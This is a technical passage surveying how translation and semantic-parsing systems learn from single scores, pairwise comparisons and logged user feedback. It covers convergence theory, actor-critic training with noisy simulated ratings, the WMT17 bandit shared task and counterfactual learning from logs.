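For the first column of s, the average is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. The three averages are the gradient of the expected loss, so a single row is an unbiased estimate of that gradient. With the signs reversed, they are the gradient of expected reward from the background section. No single row equals the average, and the last row slightly lowers the weight of the best translation because its loss isn't quite zero. The algorithm sees only one row per round, but over many rounds the rows appear in proportion to their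 probabilities.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

An update that is right on average doesn't guarantee that training ever settles down. For that, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy use a theorem that Boris Polyak and Yakov Tsypkin published in 1973. It covers any procedure that repeatedly subtracts γₜsₜ from its weights, where sₜ is partly random, and it has four conditions:

- The objective J is bounded below and smooth: between any two weight vectors, its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance between them.
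- On average, the update doesn't point uphill: ∇J · E[sₜ] ≥ 0. An sₜ with this property is a pseudogradient. Here E[sₜ] = ∇J, so the product is ‖∇J‖², which is never negative.
- The average squared length of sₜ is finite. If no feature vector is longer than R and no loss exceeds 1, it is at most 4R².
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. The schedule 1/t qualifies. The steps are large enough in total to reach any point, and they shrink fast enough for the noise to die away.

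Under these conditions, the expected loss J(wₜ) converges with probability 1 and ‖∇J‖² goes to zero. Because J averages over all possible inputs, the result also applies to sentences the system has never seen, as long as they come from the same source. The second condition is much weaker than requiring an unbiased gradient, so some error in the approximate sampling of line 6 needn't invalidate the theorem, though the proof assumes exact draws. The bound of 4R² depends on fixed features. A neural network learns its own features, so it doesn't automatically have such a bound.

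A point where the gradient is zero is a critical point. It may be the best policy, but it may also be the bottom of a shallower valley or even the top of a hill. Suppose the system's only feature is the number of words. "I don't care" has three, the sausage sentence five and "That is not important for me" six. If each extra word doubles a translation's probability, the three have probabilities 1/13, 4/13 and 8/13, the expected loss is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, but this point is the top of a hill. With slightly less weight on length, gradient descent leads to "I don't care" and a loss of 0.1. With slightly more, it leads to "That is not important for me" and a loss of 0.4, because shifting towards the short translation would first make the terrible five-word one more likely. A system that starts out favouring long translations and takes small steps will therefore end up at 0.4, which still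 counts as convergence under the theorem.

Richer features give training more directions to move in, but the same thing can happen with any number of features. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that if people honestly rate the outputs of a reasonable system, training will lower the loss and eventually converge, with the quality of the final system depending on where training started.

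### Comparisons and cross-entropy

The Heidelberg group soon found two faults with its algorithm. The algorithm needed impractically many rounds of feedback, and users had to give a number, which is arguably harder than giving a relative judgement. *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, August 2016) proposed two alternatives to minimising the expected loss. One uses comparisons, and the other changes the shape of the objective to try to speed up convergence.

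In the pairwise version, the system outputs two texts and the user picks the better one. The system draws the first text from its usual distribution and the second from a reversed one, in which every weight has the opposite sign, so that the least probable texts become the most probable. For the three translations, the reversed probabilities are about 0.19, 0.32 and 0.48. The most likely pair is the sausage sentence first and "I don't care" second. If the user prefers the first text, the model's ranking was right, so the loss is 0 and the weights stay the same. If the user prefers the second, the loss is 1, and with a learning rate of 1 the update lowers the weight of the sausage sentence by 0.69 and raises that of "I don't care" by 0.72. Sokolov and colleagues point out that a preference for a text from the reversed distribution is a strong signal that the model needs correcting.

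In a continuous variant, the loss is the difference in quality between the two texts, here 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This suits simulations better than people, who would have to say how much better one translation is than the other.

Drawing from the reversed distribution is awkward for neural generators, because the least probable of the 10⁹⁴ possible texts are gibberish. When Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler applied the method to neural translation in 2017, they found that drawing every word from the reversed distribution gave texts that were neither fluent nor related to the source. They instead drew only one word that way, at a random position, which gave a slightly damaged translation that a person could still compare with an intact one.

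The pairwise objective introduced comparisons to the translation work in 2016, the year before Christiano and colleagues published their method for games and robots. The Heidelberg algorithm uses each comparison once, to update the generator directly, whereas Christiano's team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to score new behaviour. The 2016 papers also used simulated comparisons.

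The cross-entropy objective uses single scores again. It raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its reward, so the rewards act as targets. Since probable texts are sampled more often, the algorithm compensates by dividing each reward by the text's current probability. For "I don't care", the multiplier is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the generator gave the same sentence a probability of 0.001, the multiplier would be 900, and drawing it once could change the weights far too much. The researchers therefore replaced any probability below a threshold with the threshold itself. For translation they set it to 0.005, which would cap this multiplier at 180.

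In return, the objective is convex in the weights of a log-linear model, so it is shaped like a single bowl, without the separate valleys of the word-count example. But its minimum is not where the expected loss is lowest. If the model can set the three probabilities freely, the minimum makes them proportional to the rewards, at about 0.12, 0.35 and 0.53. The expected loss is then 0.29, compared with 0.1 for a generator that always produces "I don't care". Dividing each reward by the total reward of all possible outputs would make the objective an upper bound on the expected loss, but computing that total would require the user to rate every output, so Sokolov and colleagues left the rewards undivided and gave up the bound.

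*Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* compares how fast the three objectives converge in theory:

| Objective | Feedback in each round | Convex | Rounds to reach accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Score for one text | No | On the order of 1/ε² |
| Pairwise preference | Choice between two texts | No | On the order of 1/ε² |
| Cross-entropy | Score for one text | Yes | On the order of 1/ε |

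To make ε ten times smaller, the cross-entropy method needs ten times as many rounds and the others need a hundred times as many. But the table overstates cross-entropy's advantage. Its ε measures the distance from the lowest value of the objective (and its rate requires a small penalty on large weights), while the ε for the other two measures only the average squared gradient. The rates also leave out constants. For the non-convex objectives, the full bound is proportional to L/ε + Lσ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the updates, so a method with noisy updates can be slow despite a good rate. In the group's simulations, the pairwise method converged fastest, and its updates had the lowest variance.

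### Dueling bandits and the price of a second translation

Bandit theory already covered learning from comparisons. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted search engines to learn from clicks. They saw no reliable way to turn clicks into an absolute value for a page of results, such as 5.6, partly because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. A relative judgement is easier to obtain. If the engine mixes the results of two ranking functions into one list, the clicks show which function the user prefers.

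Each duel compares two settings of the weights, w and w′. The probability that w wins depends on the difference between their unseen values, v(w) − v(w′), and the function most commonly used to turn this difference into a probability gives the Bradley-Terry formula. In each round, the algorithm shifts the current weights slightly in a random direction and compares the two versions. If the shifted version wins, the algorithm moves the weights a step in that direction. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

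Yue and Joachims measure performance by regret, which for a search engine is the share of users who would have preferred the best ranking function to the ones they were shown. They prove that the average regret falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4) over T duels, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many duels. The proof assumes that v has a single peak, so it does not address the problem of separate valleys.

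Random directions become less useful as the number of weights grows. The translation model in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* started with about 200,000 active features, and in a space that large almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. For methods that use random directions, the standard bounds on the number of rounds grow with the number of weights. The Heidelberg pairwise method uses a formula for ∇log p, so its bound doesn't contain the number of weights. The paper says it is the first method, to the researchers' knowledge, to learn from pairwise comparisons in this way.

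Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy adapted dueling bandits to translation to compare with their own algorithm. In each round, the dueling algorithm translates a sentence with two sets of weights and is told which translation is better. They considered the comparison unfair to their method because the dueling algorithm receives feedback on two outputs per round, and earlier theory had shown that learning from two points comes close to learning from full information. They argued that such feedback is "clearly twice as expensive" and that users may be unable to give it at all when time is short. Someone listening to a simultaneous translation of a speech can perhaps press a button to rate it, but can't listen to two versions.

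Less than a year after that paper went online, the same group recommended comparisons because they are easier for people. The two arguments are compatible. A comparison may well be easier to judge than a rating but take longer, because the person has to read two texts. Simulated feedback cannot show which effect is larger for people. For an ordinary user of a translation service, the objection about availability seems stronger, because the service would have to show two translations to someone who wants one.

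### One decision or twenty

The Heidelberg papers treat a whole translation as a single action, like one pull of a slot machine's lever. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same task as a Markov decision process, a chain of decisions in which each choice leads to a new state. The state is the network's internal summary of the source sentence and the words so far, and the action is the next word. The reward comes after the last word.

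REINFORCE gives the same update under both descriptions because it multiplies every word's term by the same reward. The word-by-word description becomes useful when an algorithm attempts credit assignment, which here means estimating which words in a three-star translation raised its rating and which lowered it.

Nguyen and colleagues use a baseline that changes from word to word. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the words so far, and each word's multiplier is the actual reward minus the prediction made just before that word. Suppose again that the three translations are the only possible ones and that the critic predicts perfectly. Before the first word, the expected reward is 0.46. After "That is", only two translations remain, and the expected reward drops to 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.35. If the generator completes "That is not important for me" and receives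 0.6, the multiplier is 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 for "not" but only 0.6 − 0.46 = 0.14 for "That". The average multiplier for "That" is negative, because texts that begin with it average 0.35, below the overall 0.46. After "not", the rest of the translation is certain, so the remaining words get 0.

The clumsy "for" is not penalized in this example. No candidate reads "That is not important to me", so no score can show that "to" would have been better. Credit assignment depends on exploration because the learner can only find out that a word is wrong by trying another in its place.

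The critic also has to learn from the single score given to each text. Nguyen and colleagues first tried to adapt Bahdanau's critic, but got no reasonable results without references and word-by-word rewards. Their own critic estimates one value at each position instead of one for every word in the vocabulary, which makes it less prone to overrating words that the generator rarely chooses.

Chang and colleagues test individual words by experiment. For a small share of inputs, their algorithm follows the current policy up to a random position, picks the next action at random from K options, and completes the output with either the current policy or an existing system that it is supposed to improve on. It then observes the loss of the whole output. It multiplies this loss by K, because each option is picked only once in K tries on average, and uses the result as an estimate of the loss from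 taking that action at that position.

In theory, this works well when K is small, as in web page layout. Their bound on average regret contains the term (KT)^(2/3) × (log(N|Π|)/N)^(1/3) for outputs of T decisions, N inputs and |Π| possible policies. With K = 50,000 words and T = 20, KT is a million. Even ignoring the logarithm and the unknown constant in front, the term only falls below 1 after 10¹² sentences. Until then the bound is uninformative, since no loss can exceed 1. Users would also see a random word in the middle of some of their translations.

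Chang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of 2ᵀ updates to reach a policy that no single change can improve. For twenty decisions with two options each, that is about a million updates. Real translation tasks may need far fewer, but the theory doesn't show that they do.

### Noisy raters and the number of ratings

The convergence proof assumes that Δ(y) is a fixed number for each text. Nguyen and colleagues list three ways human ratings are less orderly: people use coarse scales such as one to five stars, different raters give the same text different scores, and non-experts may be systematically harsher or milder than experts. In the crowd ratings they examined, a translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from an individual rater.

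When disagreement between raters averages out, the theorem still holds, and the update remains unbiased but becomes noisier. Nguyen and colleagues fitted lines to the spread of the ratings, which give standard deviations of about 13 points for a translation with an average of 20, 27 points for one with 60 and 7 points for one with 90. For the three translations of the idiom, rating noise of this size adds about 0.02 to the variance of the update, compared with 0.13 from the random choice of which translation to show. A good baseline cuts the variance from the random choice to about 0.03, and the raters then account for roughly two fifths of the total.

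Systematic error is worse, and more ratings don't reduce it. If raters consistently give high scores to fluent translations that get the meaning wrong, the algorithm converges to a critical point of the raters' average score rather than of translation quality. Rounding to a few stars has a similar effect on a smaller scale, since it can erase the difference between a good translation and a slightly better one. If raters become stricter over the months as they get used to better translations, the objective changes, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

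The theory doesn't establish how many ratings are needed either. Polyak and Tsypkin's theorem describes only what happens in the limit. The later analysis gives a rate, but it depends on constants L and σ², which the researchers could estimate only by running the training. The theory also doesn't settle when to stop. The 2016 algorithms end by selecting the best of all the weights produced along the way, which the researchers did by measuring performance on separate data with references. A service without references would have to use some of its ratings to make that selection.

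Later theory has extended the problem to feedback that arrives late, as when a user rates a translation after the system has produced others. *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) studies surrogate regret, the amount by which the learner's total loss exceeds a smoother substitute loss for the best fixed model. If the correct output is revealed after a delay of D rounds, the surrogate regret over T rounds grows no faster than D^(2/3) × T^(1/3). For bandit feedback, where the correct output is never revealed, the paper develops a new gradient estimator and tests it on classification, the task of picking one label from a fixed list.

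## Experiments with simulated ratings

Most early experiments with bandit feedback used simulated ratings. A program compared each translation with a hidden reference translation, usually by smoothed sentence-level BLEU, and gave the learner only the score.

Researchers simulate ratings mainly because human ratings are expensive. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy went through 43,194 sentences 100 times, so each run used about 4.3 million scores, and they averaged five runs. If a person took ten seconds over each rating, one run would take 12,000 hours. A program also gives the same translation the same score every time, so researchers can change one part of an algorithm and rerun the experiment without wondering whether the new raters were stricter. They can also train a comparison system on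 the reference translations and measure how much of the possible improvement the scores alone achieved.

### From parliament to newspapers

The 2015 experiment tested domain adaptation, which means making a system trained on one kind of text work better on another. The starting system translated French into English and had been trained on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. The new domain was news commentary. For each sentence, the system produced 5,000 candidate translations. The learner could only change their ranking, so feedback could not add a good translation that was missing from the list.

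| System | BLEU on news commentary |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 0.2579 |
| Bandit feedback, one score per sentence | 0.2705 |
| Dueling bandits, two translations compared | 0.2731 |
| Weights tuned on news references | 0.2854 |

Learning from single scores closed 46% of the gap between the starting system and the one tuned on references, and dueling bandits closed 55%. The difference is small given that results varied by about 0.001 from run to run. But the dueling learner improved faster and more smoothly, which Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy attributed to its using preferences instead of relying on the exact value of each score. They doubted that sentence BLEU was the best stand-in for a user's judgement, and planned to try edit counts and rating scales.

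The system in the last row needed references for only 1,057 news sentences, so references were far more informative per sentence than scores. The researchers had not expected scores to work as well as references. They wanted to know what a system can learn when no references are available.

### The move to neural networks

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* applied the same approach to a neural generator, which can write new translations instead of reranking a fixed list. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler again first trained the generator on French–English parliamentary text, then adapted it to news commentary (40,000 sentences) and TED talks (153,000). They used GLEU scores as the simulated ratings.

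They also tested two control variates, a class of statistical methods that includes baselines. One uses the running average of past rewards. The other subtracts a multiple of ∇log p from each update, estimating the best multiple separately for each parameter. The table gives the BLEU gains for generators that worked with word fragments.

| Training objective | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
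| Pairwise, yes-or-no preference | +1.72 | +0.20 |
| Pairwise, size of the difference | +1.79 | +0.24 |
| Expected loss | +2.89 | +4.18 |
| Expected loss, separate multiple per parameter | +3.00 | +4.16 |
| Expected loss, running-average baseline | +4.08 | +5.89 |

The older statistical systems had gained at most 0.82 points on news commentary. The simpler control variate added more than a point in both domains, while the more elaborate one made almost no difference. With the simpler one, training on the scores gave two thirds of the 6.11-point improvement that came from further training on the news references.

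Pairwise learning did poorly here, although it had converged fastest in the group's earlier simulations. On news commentary it reached its best result after about 8,000 comparisons, while expected loss needed 543,000 scores to reach its own best. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler count this as a large gain in speed, but a method that peaks early at a lower score may have stopped learning sooner. The comparisons were also unusual because the second translation in each pair was a slightly damaged one, so the result is weak evidence of how well people's choices between two ordinary translations would work.

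Training on scores did less damage than training on references to the generator's performance on its original parliamentary text. Performance there fell from 31.81 to 27.14 points after further training on news references, but only to 29.88 for the best score-trained generator. Scores can also cover steps that gradients cannot pass through. One version of the system replaced each unknown word in its output with a dictionary translation or the original French word. Supervised training cannot take this repair into account, but a score for the repaired text does. Scoring repaired texts during training raised the gain on TED talks from 4.85 to 5.18.

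### A critic without the reference

In both Heidelberg experiments, the learner received the exact score it was meant to improve. Nguyen and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research, considered this highly unrealistic for human feedback. They wanted an algorithm that could handle less reliable scores, and first tried the actor-critic method that Bahdanau's group had used with automatic metrics.

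That attempt failed. Bahdanau's critic had relied on the reference translation and a reward after every word, and a user's rating provides neither. Without the reference, the critic would have to infer from the source sentence which words are right, which is not much easier than translating. With only a single rating at the end, it would also have to estimate how much each of some twenty word choices contributed to that rating. Bahdanau and colleagues had found that delaying the reward until the end made results worse.

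A large vocabulary adds to the difficulty because this critic predicts a value Q for every word. Each sampled translation provides evidence about only one word at each position. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, the other 49,999 values are guesses, and the update uses all of them.

Nguyen's team switched to advantage actor-critic (A2C), an existing method whose critic predicts only one value, V, at each position. The update for each word is ∇log p times the "advantage" R − V, the actual score minus the prediction. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between V and R. Since V doesn't depend on which word comes next, it is a valid baseline. Unlike an error in Q, an error in V makes the updates noisier without changing their average.

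The experiments used TED talks in German and Chinese, translated into English. For each language pair, the researchers trained a generator on about 190,000 sentences with reference translations. They also trained the critic on the generator's translations of the same sentences, scored by BLEU. The generator then translated about 165,000 sentences in a single pass and received one score for each. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the generator on the same sentences with their references. The table shows the gains in BLEU, first for the translations sampled during this pass and then for a separate test set.

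| Starting generator | Sampled, from scores | Sampled, from references | Test set, from scores | Test set, from references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, fully trained | +2.82 | +0.07 | +1.82 | +1.48 |
| Chinese, fully trained | +1.08 | +0.36 | +0.86 | +1.18 |
| German, one pass of training | +7.07 | +2.94 | +1.61 | +3.94 |
| Chinese, one pass of training | +3.60 | +1.11 | +0.92 | +2.31 |

In the two columns for sampled translations, training on scores alone seems to help more than training on complete references, but there are two reasons to be careful with these columns. More than 95% of the sentences had already appeared in the supervised training, so a fully trained generator had little left to learn from their references. The average quality of random samples also rises when a generator merely puts more probability on the translations to which it already gave the highest probability.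 This probably accounts for part of the large gains in the last two rows, because a generator with little training spreads its probability widely.

The test set avoids both problems, since its sentences were new and the generator always took the most probable word. References did better there in three of the four cases, but scores still improved every generator by about one to two points, which is the more solid result.

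### Imitating human raters

To make the scores less reliable in a realistic way, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations that crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had rated. Several workers saw each translation next to a reference and judged how well it conveyed the meaning. The researchers took the average rating as the truth and measured how far individual workers strayed from it. They then defined three distortions, each of which turns a sentence's BLEU score s into a simulated rating s′:

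- **Coarse scales.** s′ = round(g × s) / g. With g = 5, only six ratings are possible: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.
- **Variance.** The program draws s′ from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λσ(s)². On a scale from 0 to 100, σ(s) is 0.64s − 0.02 for scores below 50 and 67 − 0.67s for the rest, so people disagree most about middling translations. Setting λ = 1 matches the crowd workers.
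- **Skew.** s′ = s^ρ. A value of ρ above 1 gives a harsh rater and a value below 1 a generous one.

The first distortion applies to any rater who uses a scale with few points. The researchers took the numbers for the second from the 7,200 translations, but chose the values of ρ themselves.

The committee example from the section on metrics shows what the distortions do. "On Friday the committee votes on the budget" had a smoothed BLEU score of 0.35. With six possible ratings, 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 rounds to 2, so the rating is 2/5 = 0.4. With only two possible ratings, 0 and 1, it is 0. A harsh rater with ρ = 4 gives 0.35⁴, or about 0.015, and a generous one with ρ = 0.25 gives 0.77. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation is σ(35) = 0.64 × 35 − 0.02 ≈ 22, so about two thirds of the ratings fall between 0.13 and 0.57. The table also includes the mistranslation in which the committee votes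 *against* the budget.

| Simulated rating | "votes on the budget" (correct) | "vote against the budget" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed BLEU | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Six possible ratings (g = 5) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Two possible ratings (g = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Human-sized variance (λ = 1) | 0.35 ± 0.22 | 0.66 ± 0.23 |
| Harsh (ρ = 4) | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| Generous (ρ = 0.25) | 0.77 | 0.90 |

A2C learned as well from a scale of six or more possible ratings as from exact scores, and even a scale of two improved the generators by at least a point. With most degrees of skew, at least 90% of the gain remained. Only the harshest raters reduced it substantially, by up to 35% for Chinese, because at ρ = 4 most ratings are so close to zero that they barely differ. Generous raters reduced the gain by 7% for German and not at all for Chinese.

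Variance in the ratings did the most harm. At a fifth of the human level it made no difference, but at the full human level it cut the gain by about 30% for both languages, and the gain shrank quickly as variance rose further. The paper's introduction claims that results do not significantly degrade under realistic noise, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% loss. It would be fairer to say that the method still works with human levels of noise, but less well.

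The simulated ratings are also probably easier to learn from than real ones. Their noise depends only on the score, so a simple greeting and a dense legal clause with the same BLEU score get the same spread of ratings. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect real noise to depend on the sentence. They also measured disagreement against average human ratings but applied it to BLEU scores. A translation with a BLEU score of 0.1 gets a standard deviation of only 6 points, whereas the crowd data would imply about 30 if people considered the same translation middling. The crowd workers also saw a reference translation, which an ordinary user of a translation service doesn't have.

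### A public test on product descriptions

In 2017, Amazon and Heidelberg University invited other teams to try the problem at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017, *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*). Each team trained a German–English system on general text such as news and parliamentary proceedings, then connected it to an Amazon server. The server sent 1,297,974 product descriptions one at a time. For each, the system could submit only one translation, and it had to receive a score before the server sent the next one.

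WMT (2017) had announced that feedback would combine several quality measures. Sokolov and colleagues dropped this plan to avoid complicating the task, and the server returned smoothed sentence-level BLEU instead.

The task was already difficult because a learner that translated accurately would often get a poor score. Editors had rewritten many of the references to make the product pages read better, and about half of the data came from translations in the other direction, with the original English as the reference. For example, "für starke, glänzende nägel" means "for strong, shiny nails", but its reference was "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine".

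Eight teams registered, four used the practice server, and only two started the full training run, one from the University of Maryland and one from LIMSI, a French laboratory. The organisers also entered several of their own systems. The table shows the total score and the average score per sentence for some of the systems that finished.

| System | Learned from the scores | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
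| German text copied unchanged | No | 64,482 | 0.050 |
| Statistical, fixed | No | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Statistical, expected loss | Yes | 225,535 | 0.174 |
| Neural, fixed | No | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Neural, expected loss | Yes | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Neural, expected loss with running-average baseline | Yes | 212,703 | 0.164 |
| Maryland, selected training data | No | 248,333 | 0.191 |

Only one learner beat the fixed version of itself, by 7%. The same learner with a running-average baseline did worse than the fixed system, although that baseline had been the most useful addition in the Heidelberg experiments a few months earlier. Exploration explains some of the learners' poor results, because the total counts every poor translation they tried. The successful learner was scheduled to reduce its exploration after 700,000 sentences by sharply lowering its temperature. The temperature divides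 the logits before the softmax, so at low values the generator chooses its most probable word nearly every time. By the organisers' formula, the temperature fell below 0.01 within about 460 sentences and the learning rate fell to practically zero even sooner, so the learner was no longer learning for almost half of the run.

The winning system didn't use the scores. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, collected German product descriptions from the server and picked out the general training sentences that most resembled them. Training on this selection raised BLEU by about 1.5 points. They then added A2C, which at first lowered BLEU by about 3 points because the system had to sample its translations. On the practice data it took some 40,000 sentences to make up the loss, and a real service would have shown those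 translations to customers. This result may overstate how quickly A2C learns, since the critic had already trained on 320,000 scores from the practice server. On the full run, a bug sent some translations in the wrong order, so A2C was never fully tested.

The LIMSI entry used a simple reward model. Wisniewski (2017), in *LIMSI Submission for WMT'17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*, trained a linear regression to predict a translation's score from 32 features and built an adapted system that chose the candidates with the highest predictions. For each sentence, a standard bandit algorithm called UCB1 picked either this system or the original one. It chose the system j with the highest value of

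average score of j + √(2 ln t / nⱼ)

where t is the number of sentences so far and nⱼ is how often it has picked j. The second term favours systems it has rarely tried. On the practice data, UCB1 picked the original system 91% of the time, and the combination still scored lower than the original system would have alone (6,534 against 6,970). The regression's mean squared error was about 0.06, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.24. The original system's average score was only 0.17, so the predictions were much too rough to tell good candidates from bad ones.

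Sokolov and colleagues called the results promising. One learner, given a single score per sentence, beat its starting point on difficult commercial data, but only by a small margin, and the other learners did not improve. Choosing better training data helped more than learning from 1.3 million scores.

### Where people and BLEU would disagree

The experiments with distorted scores are good evidence that A2C can find a signal under a certain amount of noise. They cannot show how much of that signal real ratings contain, because every simulated rating is a distorted BLEU score. In the committee example, the mistranslation stays ahead of the correct translation under every distortion, except that random noise with human-sized variance reverses the order about one time in six. People who understood both sentences would nearly always rate the correct translation higher, so a system that learned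 from their ratings would be updated in a different direction.

All of these studies also measured their final systems with BLEU, so their results don't show whether readers would have rated the output higher. Google had already found that training on GLEU can raise BLEU scores without changing readers' ratings.

In some cases, though, human ratings might train a system better than simulated ones. When Wisniewski investigated his negative result, he found many good translations with very low scores. His system had correctly translated "einfach genial und absolut cool !" as "simply brilliant and totally cool !", but the server gave it 0.0086 out of 1.

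## Feedback logged from users of working systems

People who use a translation service constantly judge its output by rating translations, clicking on them or ignoring them. The company can store each source text with the translation it showed and the user's reaction. This log costs almost nothing to collect and comes from real users, but it records their reactions to an older system's output, and the company wants to use it to train a new system.

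### Why companies learn from logs

The bandit algorithms described so far update the generator after every score. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017), Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler call this unrealistic for a commercial service. Updating a live system adds delay, and companies want to test each new version before customers see it. If the company logs user feedback instead, engineers can train a system offline, test it and discard it if it is worse.

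Researchers call this off-policy or counterfactual learning, because the new policy did not choose the texts that users judged. The standard correction is inverse propensity scoring. It multiplies each logged reward by the ratio

p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)

so a text that the new policy would produce three times as often counts three times as much.

The three translations of "Das ist mir Wurst" have rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The old system draws them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one would use 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new system's expected reward is 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.54 = 0.74. The ratios of new to old probability are 0.2, 1 and 3, so the average weighted reward in the old system's log is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.9, which is also 0.74.

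This works only if the old system has some chance of showing every text that the new one might produce. Commercial systems always show the translation they rank first, because a less probable one is usually worse. The log for this sentence would therefore contain only "That is sausage to me". The old system's probability of showing it was 1, so the ratio is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 instead of 0.74. No weighting can fix this, because no user ever saw "I don't care". John Langford and two co-authors showed in 2008 that learning from logs is impossible in general unless the old system explores enough.

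Even with exploration, a log can give a poor estimate of a new system's quality. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) sampled an old system's translations of 10,000 sentences, scored them with BLEU, and used three weighting methods to estimate the BLEU score of a better system. The estimates were off by 4 to 8 points on TED talks and by 1 to 8 points on news. The better system was less than 3 points ahead of the old one on the test data, so most of the errors were larger than the improvement.

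### Deterministic propensity matching

Lawrence and colleagues tried to learn from logs without exploration anyway. Their simplest objective sets the old system's probability to 1 for every logged translation:

V = (1/n) Σ rₜ p(yₜ|xₜ)

Here n is the number of entries in the log, rₜ is the logged reward and p is the new policy. This is called deterministic propensity matching. It has a serious flaw that appears even in a log with two entries. Suppose the entries belong to two different source sentences, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy gives each logged translation a probability of 0.5. Then V is (0.45 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.25.

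Raising either probability increases V. The translations belong to different sentences, so both probabilities can reach 1, where V is highest. The policy then reproduces the bad translation as reliably as the good one. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that the same thing happens with any log in which all rewards are positive.

The remedy is to divide by the total probability that the new policy gives to the logged translations:

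V′ = Σ rₜ p(yₜ|xₜ) / Σ p(yₜ|xₜ)

For the two entries, V′ is (0.9p₁ + 0.1p₂) / (p₁ + p₂), which is 0.5 at the start. Its derivative is 0.8p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)² with respect to p₁ and −0.8p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)² with respect to p₂. The first is always positive and the second always negative, so training now moves probability towards the good translation and away from the bad one.

| Reward | Probability | Derivative of V | Derivative of V′ |
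|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

For a log of any length, the gradient of V′ is Σ qₜ (rₜ − V′) ∇log p(yₜ|xₜ), where qₜ is entry t's share of the total probability. The normalisation acts as a baseline by subtracting V′, the weighted average reward in the log, from each reward. In live learning, a missing baseline only makes the updates noisier, because new samples correct the error, but a log provides no new samples.

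The self-normalised objective also has a weakness, because it depends only on the ratios between probabilities. Suppose the log has a third entry with a reward of 0.8. If the policy gives the three translations probabilities of 1, 0 and 1, V′ is 0.85. If it gives them 0.01, 0 and 0, V′ is 0.9. The second policy scores higher even though it gives almost no probability to two good translations. Stopping training early helps, but nothing controls where the freed probability goes, and it may go to translations worse than the logged ones.

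To guard against this, Lawrence and colleagues added a reward model. They trained a regression on the log and used it to predict a reward r̂ for every candidate translation, which gives the objective

(1/n) Σ [(rₜ − r̂ₜ) q̃ₜ + Σ r̂(xₜ, y) p(y|xₜ)]

where q̃ₜ is the probability of the logged translation divided by the average over the log, and the inner sum runs over all candidates y. The inner sum favours candidates with high predicted rewards, including ones that no user has seen. The first term corrects the prediction wherever the log contains an actual score. A refined version multiplies the predictions by a constant chosen to reduce the variance.

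The experiments tested all of these methods on domain adaptation, with sentence-level BLEU as the simulated feedback. The table gives the gain in BLEU over the old system.

| Training | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised objective | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With reward model | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| With scaled reward model | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuned on references | +2.82 | +2.81 |

On TED talks, the reward model's prediction for a single translation was off by 15 BLEU points on average, though its overall mean was nearly right. Using it still more than doubled the gain on those talks. Letting the old system sample its translations, as the theory requires, made little difference. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that varied inputs already provide some exploration. The same source word gets different translations in different sentences, so the log contains several versions of it with different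 scores. That seems plausible for common words, but it wouldn't help with an idiom that the system always translates in the same wrong way.

### Yes-or-no judgements of database queries

Semantic parsing, which turns a question into a query that a database can execute, offered a way to test these objectives with human feedback. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) used questions about OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map database. Few people can write such queries, and checking the answers is not much easier. For example, the database's answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?" was 951, which is hard to verify.

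The interface translated each query into short statements, such as that the town was Paris, and users marked each statement as right or wrong. Nine recruited users judged 995 queries, taking an average of 16.4 seconds per query, and marked 531 as entirely correct. A script then matched each judgment to the query tokens it concerned, so the parser could learn from the correct parts of a faulty query. This largely solves the credit assignment problem that a single rating for the whole query creates.

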